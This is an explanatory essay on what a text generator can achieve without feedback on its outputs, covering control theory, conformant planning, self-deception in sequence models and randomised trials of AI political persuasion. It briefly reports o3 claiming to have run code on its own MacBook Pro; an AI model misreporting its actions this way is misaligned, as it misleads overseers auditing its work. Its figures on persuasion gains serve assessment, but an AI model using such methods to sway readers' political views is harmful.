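# Acting without feedback: what a text generator can bring about when it cannot see the effects of its outputs

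## What it means for a text generator to act without feedback

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could follow. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, where $w_1 \dots w_n$ is the context, the text that the model can read while it generates. The run ends when the program reaches an end marker or a length limit, and the text generated from the prompt is called a completion. The model and the sampling program together make up the generator.

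Chat assistants work the same way. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a documentation page for programmers, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the programmer's software resends the earlier messages, including the model's own answers, with the new message at the end. A conversation is therefore a series of completions connected by the text that the software resends.

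Human writing is full of people who speak and want things, so a model must predict these people to predict the writing well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, include a short story completed by a model trained only to predict text. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the generator needs some model of what David wants and what Linda does not know. David is a character, meaning a speaker or agent whose words or actions the generator produces. Marks and colleagues describe the helpful Assistant in a chat product as another character, refined by further training, though they are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's behaviour.

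A character exists only in the text and the probabilities that follow from it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. When the guesser gives up, a chat model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object. Unless the software gives the model a hidden place to write the object down, only the text so far constrains the answer.

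Such a character can still affect the world, because people and programs act on text. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) lists four routes: generated text goes onto web pages, users ask for plans and carry them out, other software takes the text as input, and readers change how they think about something. Shanahan and colleagues add that a character with access to email or a bank account can do real damage, and that a user tricked into sending real money would find little comfort in learning that the swindler was only a role. None of these routes requires feedback to the generator. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) uses the stateless chat model as its example of one-way influence. The model's answer can change what a user does, but no lasting model receives the user's reaction and behaves differently afterwards because of it.

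### Open and closed loops

Control engineers say that a system runs in open loop when its actions do not depend on observations of their results. A boiler on a timer, for example, burns for two hours every morning whether the house is freezing or already warm. A boiler on a thermostat runs in closed loop, because a sensor measures the temperature that the boiler has helped to produce, and the reading switches the burner on or off. The timer gets the rooms about right on most mornings because somebody who knew the house and the usual weather set it, but it fails when someone has left a window open.

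A completion is like the boiler on the timer. If $x$ is the prompt and $w_1 \dots w_m$ the completion, its probability is

$$P(w_1 \dots w_m \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(w_k \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{k-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already drawn, not on what the text does after delivery. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to persuade a landlord to repair the heating. The generator can write a polite letter or a threatening one, and can include a paragraph in case the landlord says he can't afford the repair. But if the second sentence annoys him, the generator cannot soften the third in response. If the tenant sends the letter and never returns to the chat, and no other trace of the outcome reaches the generator, the letter is a single text, meaning an output delivered once, with no later input that depends on its effect.

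A system can act toward a goal without feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described a snake striking at a frog so quickly that a signal from the eye would probably arrive too late to alter the movement. They classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. They also held that reaching a goal requires some signal from it at some time, which the snake gets when it sees the frog before striking. A text generator gets the corresponding information from the prompt and from whatever it learned from its training text. Rosenblueth and colleagues judged continuous feedback more effective, particularly when the target moves.

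### Rereading one's own text is not observing its effect

The model reads its own output, which is easy to mistake for feedback. Each new token enters the context and influences the next. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the output then becomes part of the model's own "sensory" state, with no distinction between what the model wrote and what came from outside.

Gordon Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), a post that argued for restricting such systems, defined a closed-loop system as one whose outputs return to it as inputs. By that definition, every language model is closed-loop from its second token onward. In the comments, Jordan Reynolds proposed instead that a loop closes when an evaluation of how well the output served some objective returns to the input. A model that only receives its own output back is autoregressive, meaning that it computes each step from its previous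 steps, but it need not be closed-loop. Rosenblueth and colleagues had made much the same distinction in 1943. They wrote that engineers use "feed-back" broadly for any output that re-enters a machine as input, as in an amplifier, and more narrowly for control by the remaining distance from a goal, which is the sense they adopted.

Reynolds's condition is a little too strict for judging a deployment, because a model can receive feedback without anyone computing a score against an objective. Suppose the tenant writes back that the landlord laughed at the letter. That message depends on what the letter did, and the model can use it in the next completion, so the observed results of earlier actions can influence later ones. A workable test for feedback is whether anything the model reads afterwards would have been different if its output had had a different effect. The tenant's message would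 differ depending on whether the landlord gave in or took offence, but the letter's own tokens would be the same, so the model cannot tell which happened by rereading them.

A generator can also write the missing report of what happened next. The tenant's letter might continue as a story in which the landlord phones the next day and apologises, but the generator has only predicted that call. This happens outside fiction too. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own external MacBook Pro. Such text reads like an observation but isn't based on any event, so anyone auditing a transcript has to check where each reported result came from.

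A model that rereads its draft can still find a contradiction or apply a rule that it missed the first time. *LLM-as-RNN* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this kind of checking helps. It tests a language model that makes a sequence of predictions and revises a written memory after each one. The feedback for these revisions normally comes from the true outcome, but in one variant it comes from a second language model that criticises the prediction against written guidelines. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, the share of cases in which the top-ranked prediction was right fell from 0.5524 with true outcomes to 0.3077 with the critic. On weather data, a measure of agreement fell only slightly, from 0.7483 to 0.7203. The version with the critic still beat a baseline without any such process. Criticism can therefore improve predictions even when the critic doesn't know the outcome,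 but how far it falls short of feedback from the true outcome varies greatly with the task.

In an intermediate case, software measures the text but not its effect on readers. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested whether models could write passages within a set band of difficulty. With a single prompt, they missed the band in 68 to 79 percent of samples, writing passages that were too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the three highest. When a program measured each draft and sent back a diagnosis for editing, three models hit the band in 92.5 to 98.8 percent of cases, after fewer than two rounds of edits on average. The models received feedback on the measured difficulty of each passage, but none on whether any pupil understood it.

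### Degrees of feedback, and four properties of a channel

Control theory classifies systems as either open-loop or closed-loop, but the distinction is less clear in real systems. Worley conceded that no system is truly open-loop, because the physical world may carry any system's outputs back to it, and that engineers make machines effectively open-loop by having them ignore weak signals. He also noted that a language model with fixed weights can look open-loop at one level and closed-loop at another, where context or memory changes its behaviour. A reply under the post said that some systems are more closed than others because they get more information back and use it more extensively.

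A feedback channel is any route by which an effect of an output returns to the generator, either as input or as a change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kulveit and colleagues, who compare language models with a neuroscientific theory of how brains perceive and act, call a feedback loop tighter when it runs on a shorter timescale, when successive models share more of their weights, and when interaction makes up more of the training data. These criteria suit training in particular, but four properties matter for feedback channels in general.

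Delay matters first, because feedback that arrives after the last chance to act cannot guide that action. In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says that when he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once, and that language models lack this fast loop. A chat reply may take a minute. Kulveit and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a new generation of a model finished training only about once a year.

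The amount of information in feedback also varies. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested this with models that translate ordinary sentences into a formal logic for describing behaviour over time. Some runs received corrections that identified the fault, such as a wrong time interval or an omitted constraint. The others were told only that the answer was wrong and to try again. Both groups had the same opportunity to retry, but accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with the specific corrections across four models. Being told only that an answer is wrong is still feedback, because it rules something out, but the generator has to guess what to change.

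Attribution is the ability of the generator, or whoever trains it, to connect an observed change with the output that caused it. Chen and Chen describe DRN, a news recommender that updates its choices from a record linking each list it showed to the clicks that followed. By contrast, a model might write an advertisement and later read that the product sold well. The season or a price cut may have caused the sales, and the model cannot tell from the sales figure alone whether the advertisement contributed.

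Finally, feedback differs in what receives it. An effect may return to the current run in time for the generator to revise its next step, reach a later session, or alter the weights and so affect every future session. A person who examines one conversation will see only the first of these.

A good feedback channel does not ensure that a model corrects its errors well. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models correct and complete reports of their errors on text tasks that a program could check. The models still performed very differently, even when they started from matched drafts, and size alone did not explain the differences. Observing an error, turning the report into a useful change and finishing the task proved to be separate abilities. The tasks had fixed goals and no changing environment, so the result is limited evidence about harder settings. It does mean that the four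 properties describe an opportunity for correction, and that how well a given model uses it must be measured separately. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a similar problem in a machine that follows a moving light and overshoots each correction, so that it swings ever wider and misses.

For a text generator there are five channels to look for:

- Replies: a person reads the output and writes back, and the next completion has that message in its context.
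- Program output: software runs or processes the text and returns a result, for instance an error message.
- Retrieval: the system fetches documents, for example by web search, and places them in the context, where some may describe what an earlier output caused.
- Memory: software stores notes or past conversations and puts them into the context of later sessions, as Hermes Agent, a personal assistant that Chen and Chen discuss, does with its notes and a profile of the user.
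- Training: developers change the weights by means of past outputs or people's reactions to them.

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers describe the human preference ratings that developers use to tune chat models as a closed-loop signal. That description is right for the outputs that the raters saw. Kulveit and colleagues add that this loop runs during training, and that the model's behavior after release does not enter it unless developers also collect data from deployment.

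Anyone assessing a deployment should first estimate what a single text can do to the readers and programs that receive it. A text can affect them with or without a return path, and the estimate also indicates which effects there would be to observe. The assessor should then look for each of the five channels separately and ask about its delay, information, attribution and recipient. The presence or absence of one channel does not show whether another exists. For example, a service that starts every session with an empty context may still save the conversations and train the next model on them.

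## How to work out what a plan can achieve when its results are never seen

In simple cases one can calculate exactly how much worse a plan does without feedback, and sometimes it does no worse. Let $x(t)$ be the state of a system at step $t$ and $u(t)$ the action at that step. Suppose a planner knows the starting state and the rule $x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))$, and nothing else affects the system. A closed-loop controller would observe each state and then pick an action. The planner can calculate that controller's first action in advance, then the state it leads to, then the second action, and so on. Carrying out the resulting list of actions without observing anything produces the same states, so the best open-loop plan is as good as the best closed-loop one.

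Observing results cannot make the best achievable result worse if it uses no time or other resources. Carpentier's lecture slides *Dual Effect in Stochastic Optimization* (2015) describe open-loop decisions as fixed values and closed-loop decisions as functions of the information that arrives along the way. A function can return the same value whatever its input, so a closed-loop controller can always copy a fixed plan.

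### What disturbances cost

The two kinds of control differ once something unforeseen can happen on the way. Take a boat that is $x$ metres off its course, with

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the helmsman's correction and $w(t)$ a push from the wind. The pushes are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the boat starts on course. Adding up ten steps gives

$$x(10) = \sum_{t=0}^{9} u(t) + \sum_{t=0}^{9} w(t).$$

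A helmsman who cannot observe the boat's position has to choose every correction before setting out. These corrections can shift the boat's average position but not the spread around it. The variances of independent pushes add, so the error after ten steps has variance 10 under any plan. The best plans have corrections that sum to zero, such as leaving the rudder alone, and the typical miss is then $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2 metres.

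A helmsman who can see the error $x(t)$ can set $u(t) = -x(t)$ and cancel all of it at each step. Then $x(t+1) = w(t)$, so the only error left is the latest push, which has variance 1. No controller can do better, because that push comes after the last correction.

The timing of the observations matters more here than their number. Since only the final position counts and a correction can be any size, one look just before the last correction does as well as a look at every step. A single look at step 5 leaves five uncorrected pushes and a variance of 5. If every reading arrives $d$ steps late, the variance settles at $d+1$. Lecturers at the University of Washington likewise warn robotics students that errors accumulate when steering commands are calculated from a model of a car, without measurements.

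However, some systems shrink errors over time, and others magnify them. If we replace $x(t)$ on the right-hand side with $a\,x(t)$, the open-loop variance after ten steps becomes $1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{18}$. For $a = 0.5$ this is about 1.33, not much worse than the closed-loop value of 1. For $a = 2$ it is 349,525, while the closed-loop value is still 1. An office that corrects small mistakes on a form is like the first system, and a quarrel in which each misunderstanding leads to a larger one is like the second. For a text generator, the disturbance is whatever the prompt and the training text leave uncertain about the reader, such as the landlord's mood on opening the letter.

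Uncertainty also changes which plan is best. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, studied systems whose parameters the controller doesn't know, and identified caution and probing as two features of good control. Caution means acting less strongly than one would with full knowledge. Suppose an action of size $u$ moves the state by $bu$, the target is 1, and $b$ has mean 1 and variance 1. The expected squared error is $2u^2 - 2u + 1$, which is smallest at $u = 0.5$, half the action that would be right if $b$ were certainly 1. Probing means acting partly to learn. A blind planner has reason to be cautious but none to probe, because a probe helps only if someone sees its result before a later action.

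Observation can also take more effort than it is worth. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* describes an algorithm for such cases, which learns when to take several actions in a row without observing.

### Plans that work whatever the facts are

Variance describes how far a blind plan misses on average, but some tasks require a plan that is guaranteed to work. Researchers in artificial intelligence study this problem as conformant planning. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) defines it as finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, whatever uncertain effects the actions have, without gathering information along the way. The paper traces the problem to Donald Michie's blind robot of 1974, a machine without sensors that could start anywhere in a room and must still be certain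 to reach its goal. A more practical case is a microprocessor at power-up, whose internal state is unknown.

The standard example is the "bomb in the toilet". One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet defuses the bomb. If nothing else can go wrong, the planner dunks both. Cimatti and Roveri use a harder version in which dunking may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet must be flushed before anything can be dunked in it. The toilet may already be clogged at the start, and it must be clear at the end. Their solution is to flush, dunk package 1, flush, dunk package 2, and flush again.

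One can check such a plan by keeping a list of every state the world might be in, which planners call a belief state. The list starts with four entries, because the bomb may be in either package and the toilet may be clear or clogged. The first flush removes the clogged cases. Dunking package 1 then either defuses the bomb or leaves it live in package 2, and it may clog the toilet, which the second flush clears. Dunking package 2 defuses the bomb if it is still live, and the last flush clears the toilet. The plan is certain to succeed, though the planner never learns which package held the bomb.

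Not knowing which package holds the bomb makes the plan longer. Somebody who knew could flush, dunk that package and flush again. With $m$ packages, the blind plan needs $m$ dunks and $m+1$ flushes, so ten packages take 21 actions instead of three. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* tested planning programs on versions of the puzzle with up to ten packages.

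Dunking both packages works because dunking the wrong one does no harm. If it set off the bomb in the other package, no conformant plan would exist. Cimatti and Roveri also reject "reckless" plans, which include an action that might be impossible or dangerous in one of the possible states. Their example is starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

Finding a conformant plan is harder than ordinary planning. According to *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014), even a short plan is hard to check, because it must succeed from every possible starting state. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 such states. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, places conformant planning in a higher complexity class than planning from a known start.

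A writer can rarely guarantee that a letter will persuade, but can use the same methods. The tenant's extra paragraph about the cost of the repair does little harm if the landlord can afford it, though a letter can't easily be both friendly and threatening. A text can also include instructions that depend on what happens, such as "if he refuses, write to the council" or, in a program, a branch that tests whether a file exists. The tenant or the computer then makes the observation and acts on it, so a single text can start a process that corrects itself even though nothing returns to the generator.

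### A limit on what observation can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a general bound. They measure uncertainty about the state of a system by its entropy $H$, in bits. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, and a switch in a known position has none. Control reduces entropy when it brings a system that could have been in many states into a few. Their bound is

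$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction in entropy with observation, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible without it. $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the system's state $X$ and the controller's state $C$, which is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit learned can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction in entropy. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper on the same result, specifies that $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the maximum over all starting distributions, not just the system's actual one.

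Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a system in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping without looking leaves them equally likely. A controller that sees the state can flip it only when necessary and remove the whole bit of uncertainty. But if the controller also had an action that set the state to 0 from either position, it would not need to look. Flushing the toilet and dunking a package are both actions of this kind.

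In chaotic systems, at the other extreme, every available action makes small differences grow. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit of information per step just to stop it from growing.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates the bound only for a single action based on an observation, not for a long series of them. Touchette and Lloyd also acknowledge that low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. A switch that is certainly in the wrong position, for example, has zero entropy. Later work replaced entropy with measures closer to a planner's aims. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with an extension to convex cost functions. Bania (2020) proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that feedback can improve on the best open-loop plan by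 at most a non-decreasing function of the mutual information. A controller whose actions carry no information about the state gains nothing from its sensor, however sophisticated its calculations.

### Two types of reader

The same reasoning applies to persuasion. In this constructed example, two types of reader are equally common. Message X persuades a type 1 reader with probability 0.6 and a type 2 reader with probability 0.1. For message Y, these probabilities are swapped. Repeated attempts on the same reader are independent.

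| What the sender does | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one message without knowing the type | $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1$ | 35% |
| Learns the type, then sends the matching message | $0.6$ | 60% |
| Sends both messages without knowing the type | $1 - 0.4 \times 0.9$ | 64% |
| Learns the type, then sends two matching messages | $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4$ | 84% |

Knowing the reader's type raises the success of one message by 25 percentage points. Sending a second, different message without knowing the type raises it by 29, so sending more messages can replace feedback. Four blind messages, two of each kind, persuade 87 percent of readers, more than two well-chosen ones. The messages have to differ, because sending X twice without knowing the type succeeds only 51.5 percent of the time. For a generator that can produce another message with almost no effort, varying the messages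 may be easier than learning the type. It could also put both arguments into one text, if neither weakens the other.

A reply helps only if it changes what the sender does next. Suppose the sender tries X and learns only whether it worked. If X fails, the reader is probably of type 2, so the best second message is Y, which a sender who saw no reply would also have sent. The overall success rate is still 64 percent, and the only benefit of the reply is that the sender can skip the second message for readers whom X persuaded. If the reply also reveals the reader's type, the sender can repeat X to type 1 readers and switch to Y for type 2, and the success rate rises to 74 percent.

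A hint that identifies the landlord's type correctly four times in five carries only about 0.28 bits, but it raises one message's chance of success from 35 to 50 percent. The prompt can supply such a hint. If the tenant mentions that the landlord worries about lawsuits, the generator can choose its argument accordingly, and feedback would help only by adding information the prompt lacked.

Knowing a reader's type helps little when the types respond alike. If the matching message worked with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.3, one blind message would still succeed 35 percent of the time, and learning the type would add only 5 points. The gain is also 5 points under the original probabilities if 90 percent of readers are of type 1, because X then matches most readers even when sent blind. Experiments on tailored messages can measure how much real readers differ in their responses.

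The result in this example depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose a reader who gets the wrong message and isn't persuaded stops reading. Sending X and then Y now succeeds only 37 percent of the time, since most type 2 readers never reach Y. A sender who knows the reader's type still succeeds 84 percent of the time with two messages. Making more attempts can replace feedback only when a wrong attempt does little harm, as with the packages.

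### When a model writes the missing reply

These calculations assume a planner who knows which facts are missing. A generator may not know this, because it can make up the missing facts, such as the landlord's apologetic phone call. If a chat transcript ends with the assistant's message, a base model (one trained only to predict text) may well continue with the user's answer and then the assistant's response to it. Developers of chat products prevent most of this by training the model to end its turn and having the software stop there.

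Acting on invented feedback can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the helmsman cannot see the boat's position but imagines a push of wind at each step, drawn with the right variance, and steers against it. The ten real pushes contribute a variance of 10. Steering against the nine imagined pushes that come before the last correction adds 9. The total is 19, compared with 10 for leaving the rudder alone, even though the helmsman has the wind's statistics exactly right.

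Imagined replies can help a generator choose a plan. It might write a dozen possible replies from the landlord to each of several drafts, then recommend the draft that does best on average. It would be a mistake to treat one of these imagined replies as what the landlord actually said.

### Taking one's own guesses for evidence

A model's own actions can lead to a similar error, even without an invented reply. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this an auto-suggestive delusion. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records do not show what the expert knew.

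Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there. When the model itself has to choose, it picks either box with probability one half. Its choice then enters the context, where it looks exactly like the expert's. The model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the choice of box,

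$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first expression describes seeing the expert choose box 1. The second, which uses the "do" operator from causal theory, describes choosing box 1 without knowing what the expert knows. A sequence model that treats all earlier tokens alike calculates the first when it should calculate the second.

A model that mistakes its own choices for an expert's can misuse real feedback too. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert whom the model imitates picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model mistakes its own pick for the expert's, the pick counts 6 to 1 in favour of the chosen machine over any other, while a loss counts only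 3 to 1 against it. Choosing a machine and losing therefore doubles the odds the model gives that machine over any other. In two of three printed runs of twenty rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it played that machine 19 times and won five. When the model did not treat its own picks as evidence, it explored more and found the best machine.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an illustration, not a measurement, of how the problem might look in a language model. Asked who wrote a research paper, the model guesses "Maxwell". The text it is continuing now names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model elaborates on the guess instead of doubting it. Similarly, if the generator guesses in the second sentence of the tenant's letter that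 the landlord ignored an earlier complaint, the rest of the letter may build on that complaint.

To test the mechanism, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches, ten of which have the same correct setting in every game, while the other five change at random. The training records came from experts who knew the whole code and so never had to try twice. The model could learn the ten constant settings but not the other five, and it learned from the records that flipping the last switches opens the lock. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with failures marked as failures. This improved its predictions of success much more than its play. A measure of the gap between the predictions and the true probabilities fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773, while the share of games in which the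 model found the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, if the prompt contains the paper's title page, the model does not have to guess about its author. The danger is greatest when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information, as is often the case when a generator writes a single text.

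### Expecting to play badly later

Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns the model's future actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The error can arise when developers train a model on records of many players, good and bad, and then ask it for the moves of a player who wins.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the training records come from players who chose at random. Only a quarter of those who began with a diamond won, compared with half of those who began with a heart. So only a third of the winners began with a diamond, and a model that imitates winners begins with one only a third of the time. When it does, it plays the other two diamonds as well. It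 usually begins with a heart because most players in its records who began with a diamond didn't play two more.

The model already predicts its training data perfectly here, so a larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, but training on the model's own games does. In those games, starting with a diamond always leads to a win, because the model now follows it with two more. Imitating the winners of the new games raises the share of games that start with a diamond from one third to one half, then to two thirds and four fifths over the next two rounds. The chance of winning rises from 67 percent to 75, 83 and 90. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in any task with finitely many states, actions and steps, if the initial model gives every action some chance.

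They also tried the remedy on tic-tac-toe. A small model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.7125 when moving first, and 0.8325 after two rounds of training on its own games. Its score when moving second rose from 0.615 to 0.6825, although the additional training never included games in which it moved second. Their measure of incoherence for the first player fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decline only in the long run, but the experiment is still better evidence that the remedy improves play than that it does so by removing incoherence.

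The remedy depends on knowing the outcomes of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which generates text and then trains on that text alone will only confirm its own delusions. The padlock training worked because somebody had checked whether each lock opened, so the model received feedback through changes to its weights. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training chat models on human feedback reduces both errors in the same way, but their experiments used small models and simple games, and they left testing on full-scale language models to later work.

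### Does agency require a loop?

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a system that cannot observe its results can be an agent. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets out the case that it can, then rejects it. The case draws on a long-standing view that a mind is a system that represents the world and draws inferences from its representations. Somebody who reads that it will rain takes an umbrella without having seen a cloud. A language model can draw the same inference from the same forecast, and although it cannot pick up the umbrella, it can tell a person to do so. On this view, how information enters and leaves the system makes no difference to its reasoning, and a good enough model of the world suffices for agency.

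Other definitions of an agent include the loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, defines an agent as a system that maintains a goal-directed loop with its environment, which excludes a single call to a model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) compares a language model with a thermostat. A thermostat has a very crude model of the world, but a sensor and a switch connect it to the world. A language model is only a world model, and needs a person or software to connect it to anything. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require that an agent's history, adaptable repertoire and environment always influence its actions and goals. They conclude that language models are not yet agents but might become part of one, given a suitable architecture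 with memory and tools.

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an autonomous agent must maintain itself as a distinct system, have norms that arise from its own need to survive, and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. A language model fails the first two, because people maintain it and set its objectives. It meets the third only in part, and more fully when software lets it act repeatedly. By these standards, a thermostat is not an agent even though it has a feedback loop, and connecting a language model to a feedback channel would not make the model an agent either.

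Much of this is a disagreement about the word, but the calculations above partly answer the separate question of what a system can bring about. A system with a good model of the world can do without feedback where the prompt and the training text determine how people and programs will respond. A better model works in more cases, since something that looked like chance may turn out to be predictable. But if the wind is truly random, no model can reduce the helmsman's variance below 10. Similarly, a system can't be sure which type this landlord is, however much it knows about landlords in general. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* observes that an open-loop system can be very good at reaching a goal but needs someone else to improve it.

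One empirical question that remains between the two camps is whether acting with feedback improves the model of the world itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and then tries to open it and fails, which connects the word "delete" with a consequence. According to the book, no known study has tested whether such feedback changes how the model represents the world.

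## How to estimate what one text does to its readers

Researchers have measured readers' responses to machine-written texts in randomised trials. The average effect in such a trial is a good starting point for estimating the effect of an untested text, but an assessor first has to choose an outcome, such as belief, intention or action. A reader might come to believe that landlords should repair heating within a week and intend to sign a petition about it, but never sign. The assessor then needs a trial that measured the chosen outcome, and has to adjust that trial's result for the people who will receive the text.

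In these trials, chance decides who reads a persuasive text and who reads something neutral or nothing at all. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so the difference between their later answers is an estimate of the text's effect. Let $\tau$ be that difference, $a$ the share of recipients who read the text, and $d$ the share of the effect that remains when it matters. Then

$$\text{average change per recipient} = \tau \times a \times d.$$

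Multiplying by the number of recipients gives the total.

Suppose the tenant makes no progress with the landlord and asks the generator for an appeal supporting a law on heating repairs, which a tenants' association emails to 100,000 people. Suppose such texts raise support by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a fifth of the recipients read this one, and a third of the effect remains on the day of the vote. Average support that day is then 1 point higher among readers and 0.2 points higher among all recipients. The trials provide the first number. The other two, which can matter just as much, usually have to come from elsewhere.

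### What single messages did in trials

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using messages of about 200 words from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read either a persuasive message or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing, and rated the policy again. Compared with the neutral text, the messages raised support by 3.62 points for a public smoking ban and by 1.81 for an assault weapons ban. In the third trial, which covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, they raised support by 3.15 points. Two of the trials also tested messages by ordinary people, which raised support by about as much (3.36 and 2.35 points).

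*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger trial, which found a bigger effect. The trial tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in spring 2024. The models ranged in size from 70 million parameters (weights) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and each wrote three messages on each of ten political issues. A model of average size moved readers 5.77 points towards the position it argued for, compared with people who read no message. Part of the difference from the earlier trials may come from the choice of issues, because the researchers picked ones on which a previous experiment had shown people could be persuaded.

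The main purpose of this trial was to find out how persuasion grows with model size. If $E(s)$ is the effect of a message from a model with $s$ parameters, the fitted relationship is

$$E(s_2) - E(s_1) = 1.26 \,\ln\frac{s_2}{s_1}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether it grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 100 to 200 billion, so each further point requires a larger increase in parameters than the last. A tenfold increase would add 2.9 points by this formula, but another curve, which flattens sooner, fitted the data better. By that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.25. These extrapolations are uncertain because a third type of curve, which fitted somewhat worse, was consistent with gains of perhaps 5 points, and because the researchers had to assume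 a size for the two largest models, whose developers had not published it.

The larger models may have done better simply because they wrote coherent messages that stayed on the subject and argued for the intended side. Once the analysis accounted for this, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had the highest possible score for coherence and relevance, so larger models could not improve on that score.

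That ceiling applies to models not trained specifically to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compared texts from a model trained on conspiracy material with texts from one also trained on persuasive data. The second model's texts changed attitudes 73 percent more, although the effect of training depended on what readers already thought. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that this kind of later training could also matter more than model size in conversations.

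*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial with newer models. In it, 7,996 British readers saw short political opinions, some written by people and others written for those people by Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. The machine-written paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points more than the human ones. This figure can't replace $\tau$ in the formula, because it measures the advantage over another persuasive text. The advantage rose to 2.87 points where the model had greatly changed how the writer came across, for example by making the person seem more confident. There was no advantage where the model had changed this impression only a little.

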